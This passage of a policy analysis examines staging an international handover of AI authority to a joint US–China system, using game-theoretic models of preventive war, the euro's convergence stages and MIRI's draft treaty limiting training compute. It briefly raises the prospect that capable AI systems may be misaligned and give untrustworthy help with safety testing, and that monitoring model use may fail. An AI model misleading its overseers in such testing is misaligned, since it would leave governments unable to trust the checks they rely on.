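| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| A response takes 2 months after detection | 10.9 |
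| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The example also requires only enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, and at that level a secret programme would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government that wanted better odds would need more monitoring and would reach the limit sooner. The general point, that a freeze becomes harder to police while chips accumulate, depends much less on the payoffs. This is a difficulty for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years.

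A rule that inspectors must detect violations within a year may be adequate at first. But if cheating begins in month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they will have met the rule even though the follower has already caught up. At each review, the parties should therefore shorten the time allowed for detection and response.

### Dates, conditions or both

A stage can end on a fixed date, when the parties meet some condition, or through a combination of the two. Fixed dates let factories and inspectors plan and make it harder for one side to stall, but they also end a stage even if the equipment doesn't work.

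Under Plan A, governments would take the most important step, giving AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, only when they were very certain that the systems were aligned. The planners guess this might happen around 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten. Waiting for good evidence makes sense because the step is so hard to reverse. But if two rivals must both agree that the condition has been met, each has a veto, and a government that likes the present arrangement can always ask for another test.

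Waiting indefinitely is also dangerous because agreements decay. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left just over two years after it took effect. The blog concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. That limits the whole handover but is much too loose for a single stage.

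If a stage has both a date and a condition, the parties must decide in advance what happens when the date arrives before the condition is met. European governments had to settle this when they created the euro.

### European monetary union

In April 1989 a committee led by Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, proposed reaching monetary union in three stages. Governments would first let capital move freely and coordinate their policies, then set up common institutions, and finally lock their exchange rates and transfer monetary policy to a single central bank. The Delors Report gave a starting date, 1 July 1990, for the first stage only. It advised against deadlines for the others because nobody could foresee when the right conditions would exist.

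The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, added the dates. The second stage would start on 1 January 1994. To take part in the third, a country had to meet the *convergence criteria*:

- Inflation could be at most 1.5 percentage points above that of the three best performers.
- Long-term interest rates could be at most 2 points above those of the same countries.
- The budget deficit had to be within 3% of GDP, and public debt within 60% or falling towards it fast enough.
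- The currency had to spend two years within the normal limits of the exchange-rate mechanism, which restricted movements between European currencies, without severe strain or a devaluation.

Governments could start the third stage early if a majority of countries qualified by the end of 1996. If governments had not set a date by the end of 1997, the stage would begin on 1 January 1999 with whichever countries qualified.

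The exchange-rate mechanism nearly broke down before the second stage began. Heavy selling drove the British and Italian currencies out in September 1992. In August 1993, after attacks on the French franc and other currencies, governments widened the permitted range for most members from 2.25% on either side of the central rate to 15%. The wider range saved the mechanism by making it much easier to comply with. The second stage started on schedule five months later.

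In December 1996 governments concluded that too few countries qualified for an early start, so the fallback date applied. That date probably encouraged them to try harder. Italy cut its deficit from about 7% of GDP in 1996 to below 3% in 1997, partly with a one-off tax. Eleven countries entered the third stage on time. But the criteria softened as the date approached. Italy and Belgium had debts of about 120% of GDP, twice the limit, and got in because the other governments accepted that those debts were falling fast enough. Greece joined in 2001, and revised figures later showed that its deficit had been above 3% when it qualified.

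The fallback date was useful because it stopped countries from waiting forever but still required each one to pass a test. The early stages of an AI handover could work the same way. If the chip lists are not quite complete on the agreed date, the parties can start installing devices while they keep looking for the missing chips, since starting that work early does little harm. They should also expect their own conditions to soften. If a capability test stops working halfway through a stage, they will be strongly tempted to loosen the measure so that everyone still passes, as governments did in 1993.

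The comparison fails in other ways. The European economies grew by roughly 2% a year during the five years of the second stage, so a central bank designed in 1992 still suited them in 1999. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 33,000-fold in five years. The euro could also begin without Britain, Denmark, Sweden and Greece, but a handover between two powers needs both from the start. And although admitting Greece too early was very expensive, governments could still lend money and change the rules afterward. Governments that transferred their chips to an unsound joint system might be unable to correct the mistake.

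For these reasons, a missed deadline should never force a transfer of authority. It would be better for the approval to lapse, so that neither side moves more chips until both have tested the system again. The deadline could depend on capability growth as well as time. With a four-month doubling time, an approval might last until capability has risen fourfold or eight months have passed, whichever comes first. On the accelerating path, the growth limit would automatically shorten later stages. The limit would work less well after a sudden jump in capability, and it relies on each side reporting the abilities of its unreleased models.

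### Obsolete at launch

Even if every stage stays within its limit, the joint system can be obsolete by the time it takes over. A retest renews the parties' approval but does not make the system more capable.

Suppose capability doubles every four months, and building the joint system, testing it and transferring authority to it take eight months each. Each stage meets the fourfold limit, but the national systems become 64 times as capable over the three stages. If the engineers fix the whole technical design on the first day of building, using the best methods then available, then by the last day of the transfer a joint system able to handle 16-hour tasks would be policing national systems able to handle about half a year of work.

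The engineers could do better by leaving the technical design open and training the system at the end of the building stage, with the best methods available then. Their system would match the national systems when testing began. The national systems would be four times as capable as the engineers' system by the end of testing and 16 times as capable by the end of the transfer. In this example, the national systems could then do tasks that take about half a year, compared with eight working days for the engineers' system.

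The effect of this gap depends on how many chips the joint system controls. When the transfer begins, the joint system is only fourfold behind but runs on a tenth of the chips. Near the end, it is almost 16-fold behind but runs on nearly all of them. Many weaker systems with full access to the records may then be able to supervise a few stronger ones, though it is uncertain how large a gap they could handle. The riskiest period may be the middle of the transfer, when the national systems are already well ahead and still have half the chips.

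To keep the final gap to fourfold, the parties would have to finish both testing and transferring within eight months. They might test for four months and then move a tenth of their chips every twelve days. METR needs about that long to measure a single new model, so the parties would have little time to notice a problem between portions. They could instead upgrade the joint system shortly before launch, but then they would be putting a different version in charge from the one they had spent four months testing.

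## Would rivals keep to the schedule while their relative power shifts?

A party that expects to grow weaker has a reason to break the agreement early, while it can still do well in a conflict. Under one simple set of assumptions, it would do so if its chance of winning were falling by about four percentage points a year or more. Under other plausible assumptions, that threshold ranges from under two points to nearly thirty. It depends heavily on whether the stronger party will have to share the benefits of peace later.

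### Why the weakening side might act first

War destroys things, so two states could always do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division a war would produce. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, which leads to miscalculation. The other is that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, even when each understands the other perfectly.

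Rivals may not trust each other to keep to the schedule because of what is called the commitment problem. Suppose two powers agree to own the joint successor equally, and one of them is gaining strength. In the third year, it could threaten to walk out unless it gets 70%. Even if it was sincere when it signed, no court can enforce the agreement. The other power can foresee this, so it may prefer to risk a conflict while the odds are still even. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

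Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and what Russia would do with it in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but the promise would not have been credible, because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way, and their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

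During a handover, a government could start a conflict short of war by sabotaging its rival's data centres, or by leaving the agreement and racing openly for superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to such a race and concludes that the commitment problem is the more dangerous.

### How fast is too fast?

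A short calculation gives a sense of scale. Two parties divide a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. The declining party would win a conflict today with probability p, which falls by s each year. The winner takes everything except a share c, which the conflict destroys. Both parties value a benefit slightly less for each year it is delayed, at a discount rate r.

If the declining party fights now, it can expect p(1 − c) a year from then on. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, that is 0.4 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent income that starts immediately is worth 21 times its yearly amount, so fighting is worth 8.4.

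If the declining party waits, the rising party can give it at most everything this year, which is 1. Next year the declining party's chance of winning will be p − s, so the rising party will offer just enough to prevent a conflict, (p − s)(1 − c) a year. An income that starts next year is worth 1/r times its yearly amount today, or 20 times in the example.

The declining party therefore does better by fighting when

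p(1 − c)(1 + r)/r > 1 + (p − s)(1 − c)/r.

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

s(1 − c)/r > 1 − p(1 − c).

The left side is the present value of the bargaining strength that the declining party loses by waiting a year. The right side is the most that the rising party can offer it this year beyond what it would have gotten from conflict. In the example, the right side is 0.6, and the critical shift is 0.6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points a year.

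A shift that small is enough because the loss is permanent. Each point lost leaves the declining party 0.008 worse off in every later year, which is equivalent to losing 0.16 today. With no shift, it needs 40% of this year's benefits to match what it would get from conflict. It needs 56% if it is losing one point a year, 72% if it is losing two, and all of them at 3.75. At ten points it would need twice this year's benefits, which is more than the rising party has to give.

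The result is sensitive to every input:

| Change to the example | Critical shift (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 1.5 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 7.5 |
| Declining party starts with an 80% chance of winning | 2.25 |
| Conflict destroys half of the benefits | 7.5 |
| Conflict destroys 80% of the benefits | 22.5 |

Patience makes the problem worse, because a party that cares more about the distant future cares more about a permanent loss of strength. The damage a conflict would do makes the problem less severe. A nuclear war between the United States and China could destroy nearly everything at stake, so neither would start one over a few points of relative power. But leaving a treaty to race is a much smaller act than starting a nuclear war, and the two governments may disagree about how much a race would destroy.

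### Who gets the benefits of peace?

The calculation is harsh in one respect. It follows Fearon's set-up, in which the rising party makes all the later demands and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked whether any believable promise could keep the peace. Write B for the total value of the benefits, M for what a party could secure by conflict, and δ for 1/(1 + r). His condition for a breakdown is

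δM(rising, next year) − M(rising, now) > B − [M(rising, now) + M(declining, now)].

The left side is how much the rising party gains from a year's delay. The right side is the surplus, which is what conflict would destroy. In the example, B is 21 and each party could secure 8.4, so the surplus is 4.2. The rising party's conflict value next year, discounted to today, is 8 + 16s, so the condition holds when s is above 0.2875, a shift of nearly 29 points in one year.

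The two limits differ almost eightfold because Powell lets the rising party promise the whole surplus to its weaker rival in every later year. This promise is credible because the rising party would still get as much as it could by fighting. If the parties split the surplus equally, the limit is about 16 points. A treaty that gives the weaker party a secure share of the gains from peace could therefore withstand much faster shifts than one that leaves the division to later bargaining.

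The 16- and 29-point limits assume that power shifts only once. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. Suppose, in the same example, that the rising party gains ten points a year for five years, until it is certain to win. Fighting then would be worth 16.8 to it, or 13.2 in today's terms. The declining party can secure 8.4 by fighting today. Together they would need 21.6, but there is only 21 to divide, so no promise can keep the peace for the whole five years. The smallest five-year shift with this effect is about 9 points a year.

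Nobody can reliably convert AI progress into percentage points of a side's chance of winning. One crude assumption is that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' AI capabilities. If two equal powers then doubled their capability every four and every five months, the slower one's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 40% within a year. Even with a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would lose 3.75 points in that year. Real odds would also depend on armies, factories and nuclear weapons, which change more slowly, so this assumption probably overstates the shift. Even so, small differences in growth could matter a great deal by the third or fourth year.

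### Smaller steps

The handover itself also shifts power, because each time a country transfers a tenth of its chips to the joint system, it can no longer use those chips against its rival.

States have faced this difficulty with territory, since land that one side concedes can later strengthen the other. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that divide territory in repeated rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights, and the odds in any war depend on who held what in the previous round. In the model, if a small transfer changes the odds only slightly, the weaker side concedes without a war even though it foresees the demands to follow. The stronger side uses salami tactics, taking a little at a time and never enough to make resistance worthwhile.

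Rivals can avoid war and still reach an unfair result. If small gains in territory greatly improve a side's odds of winning a war, the weaker side may peacefully give up territory until it has almost nothing left. If such gains improve those odds only a little, the concessions stop at a rough balance.

Peace can fail if a state's chance of winning a war jumps suddenly, for instance when it gains a mountain pass. In Fearon's 1996 model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell found that this depends on how the model counts the costs of war. If fighting destroys a fixed share c of the benefits, a jump must reach c/(1 − c) to ensure a war, which is 25 percentage points when the share is 20%. A handover could still include a sudden jump. It might come when a country hands over the last group of chips it needs to train a leading model, or when the joint system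 becomes able to defeat either country by itself. The parties should look for such points in advance and cross them together.

The size of each portion also matters, because equal portions can become steadily more dangerous as the handover proceeds. Suppose the odds of winning equal the ratio of the chips still under national control, the joint system takes no side, and one country always moves its portion first. When that country transfers the first tenth of its original stock, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 47% until the other country follows. When it transfers the ninth tenth, it has half as many chips as its rival, and its chance falls to 33%.

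Transferring a tenth of the *remaining* chips each time would keep the drop under three points, but moving 90% of the chips would take 22 steps instead of nine. At twelve days a step, the pace considered earlier for a quick transfer, the extra steps would add about five months. With a four-month doubling time, national AI capability would more than double in those months.

The same conflict limits how much small steps can help in general. In Fearon's territorial model, nothing changes between rounds except what the parties exchange, so they can stop at any point and the balance will hold. AI progress outside the handover continues even when the handover pauses. If one side is losing ten points a year because its AI is improving more slowly, it will lose ten more points before the handover is complete if a one-year transfer is stretched over two years. Smaller steps therefore help only if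 they are also quicker, which leaves less time for the inspections between them.

### Steps that nobody can take back

A country may be unable to recover chips it has moved to the joint system. This protects the agreement because neither side can undo its transfers, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating. If one side stops transferring chips, the other can stop too, but it cannot take back the chips it has already given up.

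Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, modeled two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Each player benefits from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own. A player can punish the other for holding back only by withholding future increases, so some increases must always remain. If both moved to full cooperation at once, neither could punish the other for failing to do its part. Cooperation therefore has to rise in steps and never becomes complete.

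In one of their examples, each player's payoff is the other player's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and the next round counts 80% as much as the present one. The two players would do best together if each cooperated at a level of 1, but the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4 and approaches only 0.8. Applying the equation round by round gives a level of 0.5 in the second round, 0.56 in the third, 0.69 in the tenth and 0.75 in the 27th.

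The path stops short of full cooperation because, near that point, a little more cooperation from both sides brings almost no joint gain, while each side still benefits from holding back. In the example, the limit rises towards 1 as the players care more about the next round, but the number of rounds needed to get near it does not change. If each round took two months, 27 rounds would take four and a half years, and a capability that doubled every four months would grow more than 11,000-fold in that time. With twelve-day rounds, the process would take just under eleven months, and the capability would grow about sixfold.

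The exact figures should not guide a treaty, because this payoff is only an illustration. With other payoffs, the players may eventually approach full cooperation or be unable to cooperate at all. The model also leaves out shifts in power and the option to fight. But Lockwood and Thomas name disarmament as an application, and their reasoning carries over to chips. The early transfers could be fairly large, because each side can still withhold many later ones. The last transfers are the hardest to secure, and if a timetable announces a final transfer, each side has a reason to stop just before it.

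A joint successor, which has no equivalent when two states disarm, could partly solve this by continuing to supply medicines, designs or income only to countries that had completed their transfers. A side that stopped would then still have something to lose. This would work only if the successor were already strong and trusted enough to withhold those benefits from a major power.

### The leader and the follower

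In a handover between the United States and China, either country could turn out to be the declining side.

The leader's relative power falls if an agreement lets its rival catch up, which Plan A is designed to do. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that the plan would slow AI research and make it public so that other companies and countries could reach the frontier. He describes this as the leading power restraining itself. The planners give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

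Suppose that the leader would have an 80% chance of winning a race today and that ten years of restraint would reduce this to 50%, a shift of three percentage points a year. If the leader believes that a race would destroy only 20% of the benefits, its critical shift is 2.25 points, which is less than three, so it would do better to leave. If it believes that a race would destroy half the benefits, its critical shift is 6 points, so it would do better to stay.

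The leader's willingness to share its advantage therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. A government that agreed with him would have good reason to accept a long decline. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they regard AI as a winner-take-all race.

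The follower can lose relative power even if its lag behind the leader stays the same in calendar time. Suppose it always reaches each level of AI capability six months after the leader. With a four-month doubling time, the leader's systems are about 2.8 times as capable. If progress speeds up until the doubling time is two months, the same six-month lag leaves the leader's systems eight times as capable. Under the crude assumption about odds, the follower's chance of winning falls from 26% to 11%. So on the accelerating growth path, the follower could have reason to break the agreement even if its lag had not grown.

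Chinese officials have been suspicious of limits on AI growth, even though such limits might seem to protect China. At US-Chinese talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls, according to attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The commitment problem makes this suspicion reasonable. A ceiling set while America leads would keep China behind from the first day, in return for promises about a joint system that would not exist for years.

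Americans also worry about a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins special terms that Washington later regrets, as with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Swiss talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. He says leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about a shortage of computing power, and some think they may never catch up. An American negotiator could take such remarks as honest or as preparation for asking for concessions.

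Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Since Chinese progress largely follows American progress, he expects that slowing one would slow the other. Fearon argues that a statement of intent carries little information unless making it requires a sacrifice. With limits that bind only American companies, the United States would give up part of its lead, so the limits would be harder to dismiss as a trap. But the United States would also start losing relative power before it had received anything in return.

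Domestic politics could break a bargain that suits both countries. Powell also models a government that shares power uneasily with an opposition. If victory would improve its own chance of staying in power, the government may choose war over a settlement that would make the country richer. A handover could create similar incentives for generals or the head of an AI company if the joint successor would take over much of what gives them influence.

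### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep both sides' AI growing at the same rate, which is also the aim of an equal capability ceiling. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its own growth in strength because doing so can keep it from being attacked. In nineteenth-century Europe, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, for the same reason. In an AI handover, the faster-growing side could give the other chips or research results. But these may be more useful to the side with better engineers, so equal transfers might not keep the odds equal.

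Equal growth doesn't remove every motive to fight. Powell points out that a state may attack when deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than it expects eliminating the threat to cost. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. He did not start that war, but a handover that required two powers to guard against each other for ten years would add to the cost of deterrence.

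Money can compensate the declining party for a modest loss of relative power. In the earlier calculation, a party losing two points a year needs 72% of that year's benefits, which the rising party can provide. A party losing ten points a year would need twice the year's total. The rising party could promise to pay the rest later, but that promise would be as weak as its others, so compensation for a fast decline has to come at the start and in a form the declining party can keep. Chips under the declining party's own control are better suited to this than yearly payments, and they also slow its decline.

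If each side can veto changes to the joint successor's rules, a party that grows stronger cannot simply order the system to give it a larger share of the benefits. In the example, a veto that secured half of the surplus for the weaker party would raise the critical shift from 3.75 to about 16 points for a single change in power.

But the veto covers only what the joint system controls. Powell compares agreements between states to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Similarly, a country that still holds 80% of its chips can leave the joint system and use those chips itself. The veto is therefore weakest early in the transfer, when much of the shift in power may still lie ahead. During that period, the parties would need to rely more on equal growth and early compensation.

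As a further safeguard, Plan A would destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. Kokotajlo explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a race resuming after several years would otherwise begin with ten or even a hundred times as many computing resources. Destroying the new data centres would take the parties most of the way back to their original balance, so neither could gain much by waiting. It would not undo what each side had learned, and under Plan A the follower would have learned a great deal from published research. The stronger party would also have to let someone destroy its data centres when it most wanted them. Explosives or disabling devices that its rival could trigger might make that commitment believable, but they would also create a new way to launch a surprise attack.

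### What if nobody can measure the shift?

A fair objection is that governments will never know p or s. Under the crude assumption about odds, a shift was safe with a doubling time of 4.3 months but dangerous with one of four. The choice of test tasks alone changes METR's estimate of the doubling time by more than that, so no inspector could tell two governments which side of the limit they were on.

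However, expectations alone can create the commitment problem, because a government that believes it is losing ground has a reason to act even if it is mistaken. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as a difficulty for researchers, who can measure past power more easily than how leaders expected it to change. It is also a danger for a treaty, because both sides can believe they are losing ground to each other, even though only one can be right. Washington might think that China was about to catch up through copied models and a secret project, while Beijing thought that automated research was putting American companies too far ahead to catch. Both would then have a reason to break the agreement first.

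Uncertainty can also make the expected shift larger. A party that weighs outcomes by their probability would treat a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 points this year like a certain loss of four, which is above the limit in the main example. Steady measured growth would not reassure it if it thought its rival might be hiding a breakthrough. A more cautious party might behave differently, because it would fear the risks of conflict as well as those of waiting.

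Exchanging information would help, but each side would have reason to hold some back. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a good plan of attack, but it could not have used these to persuade Russia to compromise without giving the plan away. A country with an unusually capable unreleased model would be in the same position, because proving what the model could do might show its rival how to defend against it.

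The parties can compare timetables without knowing the exact odds. Before each stage, they could estimate how far the balance of power might shift if the slower side's AI grew at the bottom of its plausible range and the faster side's at the top. If it could shift by 30 points, they should shorten the stage or arrange compensation before it began. The range would be wide, and each side would argue for figures that suited it. But a timetable that each side could accept under its own pessimistic estimates would be much safer than one that required them to agree on who was ahead.

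## Must national AI systems be frozen during the handover?

National AI systems would need to be only partly frozen. Both powers would have to stop training more capable national systems while they test the joint system and transfer authority to it. They could keep using their existing systems for almost anything except AI research. If they limited only the computation used in training, better algorithms would offset much of the limit within about nine to fifteen months. A longer freeze would also have to cover research, which is much harder to check.

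### Four things to freeze

A freeze could apply to new training, to research on algorithms, to the number of chips, or to the use of existing AI systems. Freezing only one of these would leave gaps.

If governments stop new training, each country is limited to the models it has, but it can still run more copies of them, find better ways to prompt them, and develop cheaper training methods to use when the freeze ends. A ban on algorithm research would prohibit work on cheaper methods, though inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect research. A limit on chips restricts the number of copies and the size of any secret training run, but existing chips are enough to train much better models. Switching off existing systems would close most of the remaining gaps, and would also take AI away from everyone who now relies on it for ordinary work.

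Exempting existing systems from a freeze looks less safe than it once did, because AI now does part of the research. A country that trained nothing for a year, but used its current models to search for better algorithms, could come out of the freeze well ahead.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a freeze comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, with the United States and China as the founding members of its governing council. The treaty would stop large-scale training and much AI research but let people keep using today's AI.

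They measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. They would rather have limited the trained system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
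| Runs below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

Developers already train models with more compute than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict further training of these models but not withdraw them, because anyone can already download many of them.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared and monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so somebody with an unmonitored cluster of this size could train small models, but a banned run would be impractical. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was being used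 for, the owner would have to switch it off.

The 120-day deadline is ambitious. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips and would have difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000. Even a government acting in good faith could miss many clusters just above the limit. Missing them may be tolerable early in a handover, because the danger comes mainly from large hidden sites, but it becomes less tolerable as training gets cheaper.

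The research restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites, chip manufacturing, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. An international technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain free. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes these checks more feasible. They concede that a few people with ordinary hardware, working on another approach to AI, could escape notice.

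Chip factories would stay open as long as inspectors could track every new AI chip, and the council could limit yearly output. The head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers agreed to keep it.

Scher and colleagues also sketch how the world might get there in six steps:

1. The two governments make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips.
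2. They exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The limits take effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it under joint safeguards.

They give no dates and call the sequence hypothetical. Its weakness is that nothing restrains AI during the first three steps, and they warn elsewhere that monitoring gets harder the longer capabilities advance before it starts.

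In this sequence the freeze comes first and any joint system comes years later, with a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the limits. A handover would need the joint system much sooner. But the draft lets the technical body permit larger training runs under its own oversight, subject to a veto by either power. This exception was intended for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the two powers could also use it to train a joint successor while the limits on their national systems stayed in place.

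### Why a compute cap is not a freeze

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would improve even if training computation were capped below today's usual level, because developers would keep finding better algorithms and training data.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's estimate, mentioned earlier, is a factor of about six. If g is this yearly factor, after t years a fixed amount of computation can reach a capability that needed gᵗ times as much at the start.

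| Time under the cap | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 18 months | about 5 | about 15 |
| 3 years | 27 | 216 |
| 5 years | 243 | 7,776 |

For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the MIRI limit. A developer could train an equally good model within the limit after about 18 months at the threefold rate, or 11 months at the sixfold rate.

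The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate, but a small cluster would soon be able to reach it. To hold capability constant for five years at the threefold rate, they would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in three days. At the sixfold rate, the final cap would be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the same chips can do in little more than two hours. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years, or in 19 months at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

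The draft is a year old. If algorithms have kept improving at these rates, the limit would now have to be between 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to be as strict as it was when drafted.

A cap still slows growth in effective compute considerably. Training computation for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Sevilla and Roldán, whom Scher and colleagues cite. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of that range, and algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and doubles every 3.2 months. If the cap stopped growth in computation and nothing else changed, the doubling time would rise to 7.6 months. With sixfold gains from algorithms, it would rise from 2.5 months to 4.6. Under the earlier fourfold limit, a stage could then last 15 months with threefold gains or 9 months with sixfold gains, both too short for an 18-month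 installation of verification equipment.

These figures probably overstate how much progress would continue under a cap, because the cap would also slow the search for better algorithms. Researchers couldn't try ideas at large scale, so they might miss methods that work only at that scale. Some past gains may also be unavailable to anyone restricted to small runs. If the cap halved the pace, five years of progress would multiply the value of a fixed amount of computation by about 16 instead of 243, or by about 88 instead of 7,776. Fourfold growth would take 30 months in the first case and 19 in the second. An 18-month stage would then be possible even without a ban on research.

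Nobody knows whether the slowdown would be that large, since no country has imposed such a cap. Companies that could no longer improve their models through bigger training runs would put more of their best people into efficiency, and existing AI systems could help them. Both could offset the slowdown. A treaty that relied on it would therefore need to measure it, perhaps by checking every few months how good a model the parties could train with a fixed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues propose a version of this, in which the technical body may test models trained within the limits.

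Average rates also hide sudden improvements. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. Another discovery like it would immediately exceed the fourfold allowance, whatever the average had been.

### The case for stopping everything

The AI Futures Project calls a complete and lasting halt Plan S. Its preferred plan, Plan A, described in *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and lets AI improve under supervision in the meantime.

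The best argument for a complete halt is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Governments that stop too early lose some benefits but can restart later, whereas if they stop too late, an uncontrollable system may already exist. Scher and colleagues therefore choose a limit well below the level they think dangerous. They also want governments to be ready for a halt lasting decades, because making superintelligence safe may be very hard. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

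They are sceptical of the usual shortcut of having AI systems do the safety research. Early systems may not be good enough at it, and more capable ones may be misaligned, which would make their help of little use. This also matters for a handover, because the parties would probably want AI to help test the joint system. If nobody could trust that help, the tests would take longer and the national systems would have to stay frozen for longer.

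*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, made the case for a halt to a general audience. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, responds to the charge that a halt is unrealistic. It argues that the open question is whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, and that if they do, a halt is feasible with real monitoring and enforcement against countries that carry on.

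The MIRI draft depended on acting before AI could speed up its own development. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw little need to police everyday use of existing models, because the models did not obviously seem capable enough for such use to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that a later halt would need to control everyday use as well, a warning that looks well timed after METR's findings at Anthropic.

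Controlling use is harder than controlling training. Inspectors can restrict large training runs by checking the cables between chips, but those checks would not restrict how models are used. From outside the building, a model inventing a better training method looks much like one fixing a shop's website. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see some of what the model was asked and what it replied, including the secrets that companies and armies most want to keep. Some AI companies already screen their customers' requests, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that screening is, and think reliable monitoring may become impossible as the models improve.

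### Why long halts decay

The planners think that even a well-run Plan S treaty could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another race, perhaps under worse political conditions than today's.

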